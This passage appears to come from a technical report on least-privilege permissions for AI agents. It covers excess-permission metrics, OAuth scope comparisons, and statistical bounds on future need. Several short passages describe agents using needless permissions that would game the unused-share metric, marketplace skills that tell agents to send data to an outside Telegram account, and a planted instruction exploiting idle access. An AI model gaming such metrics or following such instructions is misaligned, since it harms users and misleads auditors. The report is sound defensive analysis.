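| Unused share | Tracking one agent over time, with a fixed unit | Adding or removing harmless permissions |
| Weighted unused share | Choosing which unused permissions to review first | A changed weight or label |
| Total exposure | Comparing ways of granting access for the same task | Task length, and the number of permissions on the list |
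| Stale-after-use exposure | Checking whether permissions expire once the agent has finished with them | Errors about which step is the last to need a permission |
| Left at the end | Finding access that nobody took back | Silence about how long the access lasts |

An agent could lower its unused share by using permissions needlessly. If the support assistant used each of its 15 unused permissions once, the share would fall from 75% to zero, even though one of those calls would delete a customer's message. Weights make this worse because using the most dangerous permissions lowers the share most. One call to each of the two administrative permissions would cut the weighted share from 84% to 53%.

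The agent doesn't need to intend any of this. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Each such choice uses permissions the task didn't need, which makes the grant look better suited to the work than it is.

Yu and colleagues measure exposure by comparing what the agent can reach with what each step requires. They don't count what the agent used, so needless use doesn't lower the exposure. Bulk export would count as unneeded at every step of an enquiry, however often the assistant ran it. To apply this measure, the shop would have to write down what each step of a task requires. It could do that in a few minutes for an ordinary enquiry, but not for every request a customer might send.

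## Tasks with more than one smallest sufficient grant

Once an auditor has decided which permissions an agent's work requires, the number of excess permissions is fixed. Choosing a better grant is harder, because two grants can both cover the work while each allows something dangerous that the other doesn't.

Suppose the shop wants a second agent that counts the drafts waiting for an employee's approval. Google accepts either gmail.readonly or gmail.compose for listing drafts, and offers no narrower scope. The agent could also read every message in the mailbox with gmail.readonly, or send mail in the shop's name with gmail.compose. Which scope counts as smaller depends on whether the shop worries more about leaks or about unapproved messages.

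### Comparing grants by footprint

The least controversial way to compare two grants is by footprint. Grant g is smaller than grant h if h allows everything that g allows and something more:

F(g) ⊂ F(h)

One grant is smaller than another if its footprint, meaning everything it allows, is strictly contained in the other's. For example, gmail.readonly is smaller than full mailbox access. This comparison requires no opinion about which operations are dangerous. If each grant allows something that the other doesn't, the two are incomparable. A grant is minimal and sufficient if it covers the task and its footprint doesn't strictly contain that of another grant that also covers the task. A task can have several such grants, and any two with different footprints are incomparable.

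Xu gives an example from Google Cloud. An agent that has to read project metadata in BigQuery can use either of two scopes, and both are minimal:

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

Oddly, a read-only scope allows 61 methods that Xu classifies as making changes. Xu infers this from the type of web request each method uses, so some of the 61 may not change anything.

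Risk weights will produce a ranking, but it depends on the weights. If a method that changes something counts w times as much as one that only reads, the totals are:

bigquery: 142 + 144w

cloud-platform.read-only: 504 + 61w

The two grants are the same size when w, the weight on writing, is about 4.4. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a weight of 3, which makes bigquery the smaller grant (574 against 687, leaving aside any administrative methods). With a weight of 5, bigquery is larger (862 against 809).

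### How many tasks have several minimal grants

Xu's October 2026 study measured how often tasks have more than one smallest sufficient grant, using the lists Google and Microsoft publish of which scopes allow which operations. There is no public record of the work deployed agents do, so Xu built tasks from the structure of the lists. A Google task consists of all the methods for one kind of resource, and a Microsoft Graph task consists of operations whose web addresses begin with the same two parts. Xu also drew random sets of two, three or five methods, each from a single Google API.

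For each task, Xu found the combinations of scopes that cover every operation and kept the minimal ones.

| Tasks | Number | Share with several minimal grants |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, delegated access to work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application access | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated access to personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, by resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random methods | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

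The figure for personal accounts is based on only eight of 24 tasks, so the best summary for Graph is about 30%. Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes within each service. In Graph, the choice is often between a coarse permission over a narrow area and a finer one over a wide area.

A provider could remove any of these conflicts by adding a permission for only the actions that all the competing grants allow, since those always include the ones the task needs. For the shop's draft-counting agent, this would be a scope that allows little more than viewing drafts.

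The competing grants can differ greatly in size. An app that edits messages in a Teams channel can use a minimal grant that reaches six operations or another that reaches 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the minimal grants reach between 248 and 12,247 operations. When Xu counted each distinct set of competing grants once, the widest grant reached more than 10 times as many operations as the narrowest in 16.7% of the sets for Google resources and 27.5% of those for delegated access to work accounts in Graph.

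Requesting scopes one step at a time, as the Model Context Protocol recommends, rarely leads to a larger grant than the workflow needs. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows, each with two to eight Google methods. Choosing the narrowest minimal grant at each step produced the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases, while choosing the widest produced a larger one than necessary in 5.5%.

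### When measures of risk disagree

Xu scored each grant on four measures: the number of operations it allows, the number that change something, the number of services it reaches, and whether it includes administrative operations. Among pairs of competing minimal grants, at least two measures ranked the pair in opposite orders for:

- 28.7% of 150 Google pairs
- 23.4% of 565 Graph pairs for delegated access to work accounts
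- 15.7% of 363 Graph pairs for application access

These are shares of pairs that were already incomparable, so on Google they apply to at most 3.2% of resource tasks. For nearly all the other pairs, one grant is smaller on at least one measure and no larger on the rest. An auditor who accepts the four measures can prefer that grant.

Microsoft also publishes its own ranking, which gives almost every permission a level from 1 to 4. An app with application access that has to list and create permission grants can use either Directory.ReadWrite.All or DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All. Microsoft puts both at level 4, although the first reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where Graph accepts requests) and the second reaches 11.

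That rating may be reasonable. An app that can create permission grants might be able to widen its own access or another app's, so those 11 endpoints could be as dangerous as the 355, and the number of endpoints is a poor guide to harm here. But scoring agents by Microsoft's level would give both choices the same score, and the report would not show which one the agent had made.

Microsoft assigns the same level to both grants in 67.4% of the incomparable pairs under delegated access to work accounts and 74.4% under application access. It also does so in 61% of pairs in which one grant clearly contains the other. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, the difference between the two groups nearly disappeared. The main problem seems to be that four levels are too few to separate permissions of any kind.

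### Which grant a model picks

Xu then gave six frontier models, each from a different company, 285 Graph tasks. Every task came with a shuffled list of minimal and larger grants, and Xu told the models to choose the one that gave the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the grant they chose was smallest on all four measures in only 66.7% of decisions.

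The second figure overstates the problem, because some lists include no grant that is smallest on every measure. In 22.1% of decisions, a model picked a grant when another on the list was at least as small on every measure and smaller on at least one, which is hard to defend. In the remaining 11.2%, the measures conflicted and no grant on the list was smallest on all of them.

In a separate experiment, every option was minimal. When the models saw only the permissions' names, they picked a grant that another option beat in this way in 32.3% of 588 decisions. When Xu added the number of operations that each grant allowed, the share fell to 12.9%. A developer who lets an agent request its own scopes should therefore probably show it how many operations each scope allows, along with the scope's name.

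### Benchmarks and solvers that fix one answer

Scoring an agent usually requires one right answer for each task. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that work with email, online shops and files. It sorts 60 skills (reusable packages of instructions) and 174 tools into five levels: observe, read, modify, execute, and bulk or administrative control. The right skill is the lowest-level one that can do the job. Among the sets of tools that can do the job, the right one is the set whose most powerful tool is on the lowest level, or, if several sets tie, the one with the fewest tools.

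The researchers designed each query to have only one correct answer. Each query in the skill test comes from a template that fixes the lowest sufficient level, and only one skill for that kind of work is at that level. Two of the researchers checked 200 queries from the skill and tool tests and agreed on 193. Most of the seven disagreements were about whether the smallest sufficient grant was one broad tool or several narrow ones.

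Choosing the grant with the fewest tools settles such cases, but the number of tools has little to do with risk. Suppose the shop's order system offers one tool that returns a customer's whole record and two narrower ones that return the address and the latest order, all at the "read" level. For a task that requires the address and the latest order, the rule would favour the single broad tool.

In FORTIS, ten models chose a skill above the lowest sufficient level, or gave no usable answer, in 35.5% to 52.7% of queries. Different prompts probably explain part of the gap between this result and Xu's 99.0%, since Xu told the models to prefer lower privilege and Li and colleagues deliberately didn't.

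Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, deal with the same choice while an agent is running. Their system sits between the agent and services such as Gmail and Slack, and the agent starts with no permissions. It works as follows:

1. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope looks up the scopes that allow each call, using a table drawn from the services' documentation.
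3. It finds the set of scopes that covers every call at the lowest total cost. A scope's cost is based on the number of methods it allows.
4. It asks the user to approve any scope that the agent doesn't already have.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best result, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 methods each accept several alternative sets of scopes.

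For the BigQuery task, this cost model would favour the bigquery scope, which covers 286 methods, over the other scope, which covers 565. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can replace the cost model, and one that counted only methods that change something would favour the other scope. But the user sees only the scopes that the solver chose, and Xu recommends showing the alternatives as well.

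Adding up the weights of scopes can also count the same method twice. Suppose two scopes allow 10 methods each and share eight of them, so together they allow 12. A third scope allows those 12 and three others. If a scope's weight is the number of methods it allows, the pair has a total weight of 20 and the third scope has a weight of 15. The solver would then choose the third scope, even though it allows three methods that the pair doesn't.

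There is still a good case for fixing one minimal grant as the answer. A benchmark needs labels that other people can reproduce, and Li and colleagues argue that controlled construction makes repeated failures easier to interpret. Users who already approve nearly every prompt may not choose better when given two options. On Google's lists, about 97% of resource tasks have only one minimal grant. However, the rule for breaking ties goes unreported. Xu proposes that benchmarks report how often an agent chose a minimal grant and, separately, how the chosen grant scored on each of the four measures.

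### Whether anyone can compute the minimum

Xu could list the minimal grants because each task was already a list of operations. Producing that list for real work is harder. In his essay *Least Privilege and More*, published in *Computer Systems* (Herbert and Spärck Jones, 2003), Schneider (2003) considered add-on programs such as browser extensions. He defined the minimum as the fewest privileges that let a given program do a specified job, and saw two obstacles to finding it.

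The first difficulty is that computing the minimum requires showing that the program does its job, and no method can decide this for every program. Schneider thought specialised programming languages might make the computation possible, and left the question to further research.

The second obstacle is that people seldom know a program's job in enough detail. Someone who installs a spell-checker thinks of the document it will check. But the program also has to read a dictionary and update a list of the user's own words, and it may store temporary data elsewhere on the network. If the supplier provides a full specification, the user has to either review a complicated document or trust the supplier, in which case the user could just as well trust the program.

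Schneider suggested that the principle of least privilege might be valuable mainly as a benchmark for judging real policies. He compared it to an ideal memory-management rule that nobody can implement because it requires predicting which data a program will use next.

The first obstacle is less severe for an agent that can act only through listed methods, because a test run can show that a set of methods was enough for one task, though not that it will be enough for every request a customer might send. The second obstacle applies fully, since the shop's description of its support assistant's duties may not mention the yearly archive.

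### What the published lists leave out

Xu's rates describe two companies' lists and tasks built from them, so an agent that mostly handles mail and calendars might meet such conflicts more or less often than 30% of the time. Xu also examined 1,500 tasks from a collection of other API descriptions and found none with more than one minimal grant. But those descriptions mostly record how a caller logs in, rather than what it may do.

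The lists also omit limits on individual resources, which can make a ranking misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that Google Calendar's scope for reading only public events allows more methods than its scope for reading events in general. A hierarchy built from methods therefore ranks the public-events scope as broader, although it applies to a narrower set of events.

Xu argues that finer detail can only make more grants incomparable. This is true of any two grants, because counting resources doesn't give either one a method it lacks. But finer detail could still lower the share of tasks with several minimal grants. If a task names a single repository, one of the competing grants may not cover that repository, or a token limited to it may be smaller than both.

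*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which least privilege applies:

- the tools an agent can see
- whether the current step requires the chosen tool
- the arguments of the call
- the amount of data that comes back
- the authority that a sub-agent receives

A list of methods says little about the last three, so two grants with identical footprints may still carry different risks.

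### What an excess figure should say about its baseline

Suppose the shop gives a reporting agent cloud-platform.read-only so that it can read BigQuery project metadata. The agent can then call 279 more methods than it could with the bigquery scope. If the shop gives it bigquery instead, the agent can call 83 more methods that change something than it could with the read-only scope. An auditor can therefore find avoidable excess in either grant by using the other as the baseline.

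An auditor who compares a grant with the best available alternative should therefore state:

- which operations the work requires, and who drew up that list
- which provider's list of scopes the comparison used, its date, and the kinds of credential it included
- whether the work has one minimal grant or several, and what they are
- which of them served as the baseline, and on which measure it was smallest
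- how the result changes with another minimal grant as the baseline

Microsoft's file for Graph marks the permissions that the company recommends as least privileged. Xu didn't use these marks, but they would make a convenient baseline for an auditor who discloses the choice. For the shop's draft-counting agent, the disclosure could be that either gmail.readonly or gmail.compose would be sufficient, and that the shop chose gmail.readonly because it doesn't allow sending mail.

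The support assistant's count of 14 excess permissions requires only the first item on the list, because it doesn't depend on which grant might replace the current one.

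## What studies have found about unused and excess permissions

In published studies of excess access, cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of GitHub workflows supposedly had too many. These figures are hard to compare because the researchers counted different things. Some compared permissions with activity logs, which measures unused permissions (A minus X). Others compared permissions with an estimate of what the work requires, which measures excess permissions (A minus N) only as accurately as the estimate. The 99.8% figure measures neither unused nor excess permissions.

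### Workers and cloud identities

The largest data set on how people use their access comes from Oso and Cyera, a data security company. It covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, or about 1,500 per worker. Workers used 4% of these permissions over 90 days, counted by type of action rather than by record. The other 96% are therefore unused permissions in the strict sense.

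Many of those permissions belong to people who did nothing. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers took any action during the 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. If the 17% pools everything active workers held, they had about a quarter of all the permissions (4 ÷ 17 = 24%), and inactive workers had the rest. Oso doesn't publish the breakdown by application that would show how so few workers came to hold a quarter. Still, the 17% is the better guide for someone about to give an agent an employee's access, because an agent will normally act in the applications it connects to.

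Oso also reports that workers touched 9% of the records they could reach, and concludes that they have 10 times the access they need. But the data don't measure need, and workers may need a customer record that nobody opened this quarter if the customer calls next week.

Oso also doesn't explain whether it calculated the 9% for teams or for individuals. If it was for teams, the figure for each account may be much lower. In an example from the earlier edition of Oso's report, 200 people can each open 50,000 customer records. Over 90 days, 150 of them log in and open a total of 4,000 different records, which leaves 92% untouched. If no two people opened the same record, the average team member opened 20 of the 50,000, or 0.04%.

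In the Salesforce deployments that Oso examined, many organisations gave administrative access to around 5% of users, while some gave it to nearly 30%. The organisations near 30% probably have more administrators than they need, since many others run the same software with around 5%.

Oso acknowledges that the sample consists of companies that already pay for tools to manage access. These companies may be more careful than most, or they may have bought the tools because their access was out of control. Both companies behind the report sell products for this problem.

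Microsoft's figure of 1% dates from 2023, when the company still sold the product that computed the Permission Creep Index. Parkinson and colleagues cite it as one vendor's analysis of identities across several clouds. Both this figure and Oso's 4% measure unused permissions, but Microsoft's describes cloud accounts and Oso's describes business applications, so the two don't show a trend from 1% to 4%. Cloud roles are so large that a low figure is almost inevitable. Google's Editor role contains 5,069 permissions, so a program that used 50 of them, a wide range of operations, would still have used only 1%.

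### GitHub workflows

Automated software is in some ways a better comparison for agents because it acts through a credential and often runs code that strangers wrote. Developers can define GitHub workflows that run jobs, such as testing, whenever someone changes the code. Each job receives a temporary token for accessing the repository.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev et al., 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged. The figure is based on whether each workflow's file contained a field that sets the token's permissions. Only about 900 files did, and 62% of those restricted the token to reading. Workflows without the field kept GitHub's default, which at the time allowed writing to the repository.

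The figure therefore measures how rarely developers changed a default. Koishybayev and colleagues argue that such pipelines can achieve most of their goals without write access to the code, but didn't check what each workflow did or required. A workflow that has to write to the repository to publish a new version counts as over-privileged, as does one that only runs tests.

The sample probably contains a larger share of workflows of the first kind than GitHub as a whole. The researchers found repositories by searching for events created by the automated account that acts for workflows, so every repository had at least one workflow that had created such an event. They describe these as the most interesting cases and acknowledge that the list is incomplete.

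Developers seem to have become more careful since then. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows lacked the permissions field, in a sample of about 380 (inferred from the paper's other percentages). The 71.2% figure has the same weakness, because developers can also restrict the token in the repository's settings, which the workflow file doesn't show.

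*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) came closer to measuring which permissions are needed. All the steps in a job share the same permissions. In one of the paper's examples, the first step fetches the code, the second lists the files that a proposed change affects, and the third posts comments on the change. Only the third needs permission to write, but all three have it. In March 2025, attackers compromised the third-party code behind the second step and made it print credentials into the logs of an estimated 23,000 repositories.

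One study examined 500 workflows, containing 12,915 jobs, from GitHub's most popular repositories. It looked up the permissions each step required in a knowledge base and combined them for each job. It counted a job as over-privileged if any step would receive a permission that it did not need but another step did. By this measure, 5,986 jobs (46.3%) were over-privileged.

The calculation assumes that the developer gave the job exactly the permissions its steps require combined. The 46.3% figure therefore measures unavoidable excess, since GitHub doesn't let developers set permissions for a single step. It also depends heavily on the definition, because two steps with different requirements are enough to make a job over-privileged. Among the 6,175 jobs with at least two steps in the knowledge base, 97% were over-privileged by that definition.

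Moazen and colleagues then ran 39 of the flagged jobs and recorded each step's requests to GitHub, so they could compare granted with used permissions directly. In 38 jobs, at least one step left some of the job's permissions unused. The number fell to 14 when they ignored permissions to read public data, which an attacker could read without them.

The recordings also provided a check on the knowledge base, which covered 123 of the cases in which a job used a particular piece of third-party code. Its list of permissions matched the recorded use in 105 of them. In at least seven, the code used a permission that the list left out, so enforcing the list would have broken those jobs.

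### Microsoft 365 apps

When researchers have no list of the permissions a program requires, they can compare it with programs that do similar work. Longo and colleagues did this for third-party Microsoft 365 apps. They found 8,232 apps in Microsoft's marketplace, but after combining several sources they had both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Each of these requested between one and 32 permissions.

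Software grouped the apps into 24 topics by their descriptions, such as file management or workspace booking. Three statistical methods then looked for apps whose permissions were unusual for their topic. All three agreed on 139 apps, or 13%. To find which permissions made an app unusual, the researchers gave each one a score. For a permission that the app requests,

surprise = log(1 ÷ p) ÷ log(N)

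where p is the share of apps in the topic that request it and N is the number of apps in the topic. In a topic with 64 apps, a permission that only one app requests scores 1, and a permission that eight apps request scores 0.5.

The researchers inspected eight of the 139 by hand and judged that six had excessive or hard-to-justify permissions. An app for booking holidays could change the calendar of everyone in the organisation. Project management software from monday.com could change how every user signs in.

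The statistical methods can only find excess that is rare among similar apps. HubSpot and Applauz, two apps that send notifications, could read conversations in Teams. A language model that compared their descriptions with their permissions rated this access as unjustified, but the statistical methods rated both apps as normal because many notification apps request the same access. The methods also flagged two apps for using permissions limited to a single team or chat, which few developers request. These permissions are narrower, so an administrator who relied only on the ranking would have questioned two of the more careful developers.

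The 13% is therefore a rough estimate of unusual requests, some of which are excessive. Longo and colleagues didn't examine what the apps did with their access, so the figure doesn't show how many permissions went unused.

### Skills that make agents do too much

*SkillScope* provides the strongest evidence about agents. It examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, after excluding duplicates and unavailable files, and confirmed that 6,590 of them (9.6%) had at least one action that went beyond a user's request. An action counted if the request didn't authorise it or if the task could be completed without it.

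The researchers confirmed each case by testing it:

1. Their software, with help from a language model, drew a map of the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts. It then picked out actions that seemed not to fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. For each suspicious action, the model wrote user requests that should lead to it, and created small test files where necessary.
3. An agent carried out each request twice in a sandbox, the second time with the action removed or disabled.
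4. A model judged whether the request had authorised the action, and whether the second run still gave the user what they had asked for.

One skill, "deep-work", records periods of concentrated work and graphs them. It also tells the agent to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram and to collect network settings and the machine's command history, though showing a user last week's graph requires none of this.

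Language models made most of these judgements. On 200 skills that people had labelled, the system found 95 of the 100 with excessive actions and wrongly flagged six of the 100 without. At that false-alarm rate, more than half of the 6,590 skills flagged in the marketplaces would be mistakes. But the researchers checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand and estimated that 94% of the findings were valid, which suggests that false alarms were much rarer in the marketplaces. They didn't hand-check the skills the system had passed, so the true share of skills with excessive actions could be higher than 9.6%.

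The system also confirmed excessive actions in 7,033 of 16,743 test tasks, or 42%. The tasks came only from paths that led to a suspicious action, so this isn't the rate that users would experience.

*SkillScope* measures actions that an agent performed but didn't need, which in the shop's case would be bulk export. It doesn't count idle permissions, so a skill could pass even if the agent had thousands of them. The flagged actions can still be useful, because another user's request might require them. When the researchers deleted these actions, agents could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. When they allowed each action only for requests that called for it, agents completed all 249.

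### What companies say about their agents

Two companies that sell access-control products surveyed potential customers in 2026. One of them, 1Password, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*. Staff at about 40% of the organisations said their agents could access data that nobody had approved for them. Respondents estimated that agents had handled about twice as much data as was approved.

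This compares what agents can reach with what was approved, so it measures neither unused nor excess permissions. In the shop example's terms, it is closer to A minus G, the access an agent has that nobody explicitly granted. Someone could approve access to far too much data and still report no gap.

Delinea asked IT and security leaders about access beyond what a task required, which comes closer to measuring excess permissions. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that respondents knew of or suspected such cases in the past year. Forty-two percent said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an agent's access when a session ended.

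Both surveys record opinions, and many respondents may have had little evidence for theirs. Only 36% of the IT respondents in Delinea's survey could always trace an agent's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. In 1Password's survey, an administrator blamed a slow investigation on "basically nonexistent" audit trails for non-human accounts. Without such records, a company can't know how much data its agents accessed. The surveys are better evidence of how companies manage agents. For instance, 40% of the developers 1Password surveyed give agents persistent access.

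### The missing study of deployed agents

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that compares granted with used permissions across a population of deployed agents. One may still exist, perhaps unpublished inside a company. Related research mostly deals with how to set and enforce permissions. For example, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, and finds that few of the systems in the literature let users edit or revoke a permission they have already given.

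The studies that do exist compare other things:

| Study | What the researchers compared | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Oso and Cyera | Workers' permissions with 90 days of use | Unused permissions |
| Microsoft's 2023 figure | Cloud identities' permissions with their use | Unused permissions |
| Koishybayev and colleagues | Workflow files with GitHub's default | How many developers kept the default |
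| Moazen and colleagues, 12,915 jobs | Each step's requirements with those of the whole job | Excess permissions, estimated from a knowledge base |
| Moazen and colleagues, 39 jobs | Each job's permissions with each step's recorded use | Unused permissions |
| Longo and colleagues | Each app's permissions with those of similar apps | Unusual permissions, some of them excess |
| *SkillScope* | Actions performed with actions the task required | Used but not needed |
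| 1Password and Delinea | Nothing measured; staff answered questions | Opinions about agents' access |

Oso may already have some of the missing data. The earlier edition of its report defines a user as a person, a service or an AI agent, and describes its sample as 2.4 million "end users". The later edition calls the same 2.4 million "workers", and neither edition gives a separate figure for agents. Cloud providers are also well placed to do the study because they already hold the policies and logs, but they would have to identify which accounts belong to agents and would miss whatever those agents do elsewhere.

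### Whether agents will use what people leave idle

Oso argues that unused permissions will become active once agents inherit them. Its report compares the 9% of records that people touched with the 100% that an agent with the same permissions would touch within seconds, but Oso labels this comparison illustrative and "not a direct finding". In the report's earlier edition, Oso also states, without giving data, that agents routinely test every capability they have.

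The first half of the argument, that agents inherit people's access, has reasonable support. Delegated access works this way, and Help Net Security reports that IT leaders in Delinea's survey said they relied on the user's own permissions to limit an agent. Oso cites research by CyberArk, another security company, in which 45% of enterprises applied the same privileged access controls to agents as to people.

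Some evidence shows that agents use more access than they need, but it doesn't show that they try every tool. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests in which six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. In *SkillScope*, 5,541 of the 6,590 skills had excessive actions in their written instructions, so in most cases the agent was following directions. Neither study shows agents exploring their permissions on their own initiative.

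Working faster leads an agent to use a greater variety of permissions when its tasks occasionally require unusual ones. If one task in 1,000 requires a certain permission, an employee who handles 100 tasks in 90 days has about a 10% chance of using it, while an agent that handles 5,000 will almost certainly use it. If no task requires the permission, the agent will use it only if the model makes a mistake or someone misleads it, no matter how many tasks it handles.

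An agent's tools also limit which permissions it can use. The shop's support assistant can't delete mail through its tool server, however fast it works, because the server has no tool for that. The 100% figure is more plausible for an agent that can run any command under an employee's account.

An attacker can use an idle permission even if the agent has no tendency to explore, as happened with the planted instruction in the live test by Yu and colleagues. Employees fall for malicious messages too, but reading messages from strangers is the support assistant's job. This is a good reason to remove permissions the assistant doesn't need, even if it would never use them unprompted.

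To test Oso's prediction on its own systems, a company could record which permissions an employee used over 90 days, give an agent the same access and similar work, and count how many different permissions the agent had used by the end of each week. If the prediction is right, the count should keep rising towards the full number granted. If it levels off near the employee's count, the agent is using the access much as the employee did.

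## Inferring future need from a limited usage record

An auditor who recommends removing unused permissions is predicting future need from past use, because the log covers the last 90 days and the new grant will apply to the next 90. *Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies*, an Amazon paper on tightening AWS policies, starts from the assumption that a policy should allow no more than the permissions observed in use. This approach works only if the logged use is representative of future use. The auditor can partly check whether it is by treating the log as a sample.

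### A permission with no recorded use

Suppose an agent needs a certain permission in a fraction r of its tasks, and that the tasks are independent of one another. The chance that n tasks pass without the agent using it is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If r were high, a long run without any use would be an unlikely coincidence. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the log:

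r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the shop's support assistant, which handled 1,200 tasks, the auditor can be 95% confident that any one unused permission is needed in fewer than 0.25% of tasks, or one in 400.

The assistant handles about 4,900 tasks a year, so even a rate of 0.25% would mean about 12 cases a year. If mistaken refunds come up once in 2,000 tasks, the shop will have to reverse two or three a year, but there is a 55% chance that none came up during the 90 days.

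If the agent handled ten times as many tasks in the same period, the bound would fall to 0.025% per task, but that would still allow 12 uses a year. The yearly figure depends only on how long the log is, so showing that a permission is used less than once a year takes about three years of records.

The bound also assumes that the auditor picked the permission before looking at the log. In practice, the auditor looks first and then lists the unused permissions, so there are 20 chances of a misleading result, one for each of the assistant's permissions. A bound that holds for all 20 at once is ln(20 ÷ 0.05) ÷ n, or about 6 ÷ n, which is 0.5% of tasks.

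### Work that follows the calendar

The bound is little help with the yearly order archive, which runs on a fixed date, not at random. The log will contain it only if the observation window includes that date. A 90-day window placed at random has a 90 ÷ 365 chance of including it, or about a quarter.

The table gives the chance of recording a job at least once for each of the three observation periods that Google Cloud offers for its recommendations.

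| The job runs | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Every quarter | 33% | 66% | 99% |
| Twice a year | 16% | 33% | 49% |
| Once a year | 8% | 16% | 25% |

Even a quarterly job can slip through a 90-day window, since 1 July and 1 October are 92 days apart.

Auditing every quarter helps only if the auditor keeps the earlier results. A tool that always looks back 90 days will show the archive permission as used for three months after the yearly job runs and as unused for the other nine. The shop could keep a running list of every permission the assistant has ever used, although the list would also include any used by mistake. A simpler remedy is to check the scheduler or calendar, where a yearly job usually appears before it appears in a log because somebody has to set it up.

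### How often something new turns up

The 3 ÷ n bound concerns one permission at a time. The shop may care more about how often the assistant will need anything that is missing from the log. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) separates these two questions, and credits I. J. Good and Alan Turing with a major advance on unseen events, made while they were trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is simple:

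chance that the next call touches something new ≈ things seen exactly once ÷ number of calls

To see why it works, imagine taking one call out of the log at random and checking whether any other call touched the same thing. The chance that none did is the share of one-off calls in the log, meaning calls that touched something no other call touched.

Suppose the assistant read orders 4,000 times, and 400 of those reads were of orders it read only once. About 10% of future reads (400 ÷ 4,000) should then concern an order that isn't in the log. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the estimate's worst-case average squared error as about 0.61 ÷ n, which for 4,000 reads means a typical error of at most 1.2 percentage points. If the shop limited the assistant to the orders in its log, roughly one read in 10 would fail.

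Counting permissions instead gives an estimate of zero if the assistant used each of its five permissions in several tasks, because none appears exactly once. If the assistant sent the email that nobody could attribute, the estimate is one in 1,200 tasks, or 0.08%. Zero is too low, since the archive and the refund reversal are still to come. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assigning unseen items zero probability, and notes that no estimator of their probability works for every possible distribution. The 0.5% bound is more cautious.

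Trimming the assistant's permissions by operation can be safe because it has only 20, and the routine ones turn up within its first few tasks. But customers place new orders every day, so trimming by record would block the assistant from reading its next customers' orders. To limit which orders it reads, the shop needs a general rule, such as allowing only orders placed by the customer who wrote in.

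For some resources, past use predicts future need about as well as it usually does for operations. If a coding assistant spent the whole quarter in the same three repositories and made hundreds of calls to each, a grant limited to those three would probably cover its later work. But some users' past operations are a poor guide to future need, as past use of records tends to be. In the AWS logs that Sanders and Yue studied, the average active user performed 66 different actions in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over the full 16 months. The averages cover different groups of people, and some may have changed jobs, but a month of logs clearly missed much of what people went on to do. An auditor should therefore calculate the one-off share at whatever level the organization plans to trim permissions.

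### Clustered tasks and changed agents

Both formulas assume that each observation is an independent draw from the same mix of work. Agents break this assumption because they repeat themselves within a task and change over time.

The 10% figure is low because it counts repeated reads of the same order. Suppose, as before, that each of the 1,200 tasks concerned a different order. Then the assistant read the order once in 400 tasks and made 3,600 reads in the other 800. Counted by task, each order appears only once, so the estimate is 1,200 ÷ 1,200, and the next task is almost certain to concern a new order. The shop should use the per-task estimate to judge whether the assistant could help its next customer.

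Tasks can be clustered too. If a faulty product brings in 300 nearly identical complaints, they provide little more evidence of the assistant's needs than one complaint would. If the 1,200 tasks amount to only 100 distinct situations, n is closer to 100 and the bound rises from 0.25% to about 3%.

Usage can also change when the agent's model changes. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) analysed 7,040 tasks across 20 models and 18 simulated environments. Four of the models each made about 13 to 14 calls per task to the current environment, but their calls to tools that look up past records ranged from 0.14 per task for GPT-5.4 to 6.41 for GPT-5.5. If a company switched its agent from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, a permission to read old records could go from rarely used to used several times per task, even if the work stayed the same.

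Training can produce similar shifts within one agent. *FrogNano* (2026) reports that a small coding agent trained in five rounds made several tool calls at once in 32% of its tool-using steps after the first round and 41% after the second, but in under 2% after each of the last three. The agent also learned to start by searching for TypeScript files. It did this on 82% of its training tasks, although they contained only Python programs, but in only 4% of evaluation runs. A log from a test environment can therefore be a poor guide to what the same agent does elsewhere.

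The shop may not know that its model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June on the same named version of GPT-4o. An effect that averaged 1.18 in May was zero in every June run. The paper's explanation, inferred from this one case, is that the provider updated the model without announcing it.

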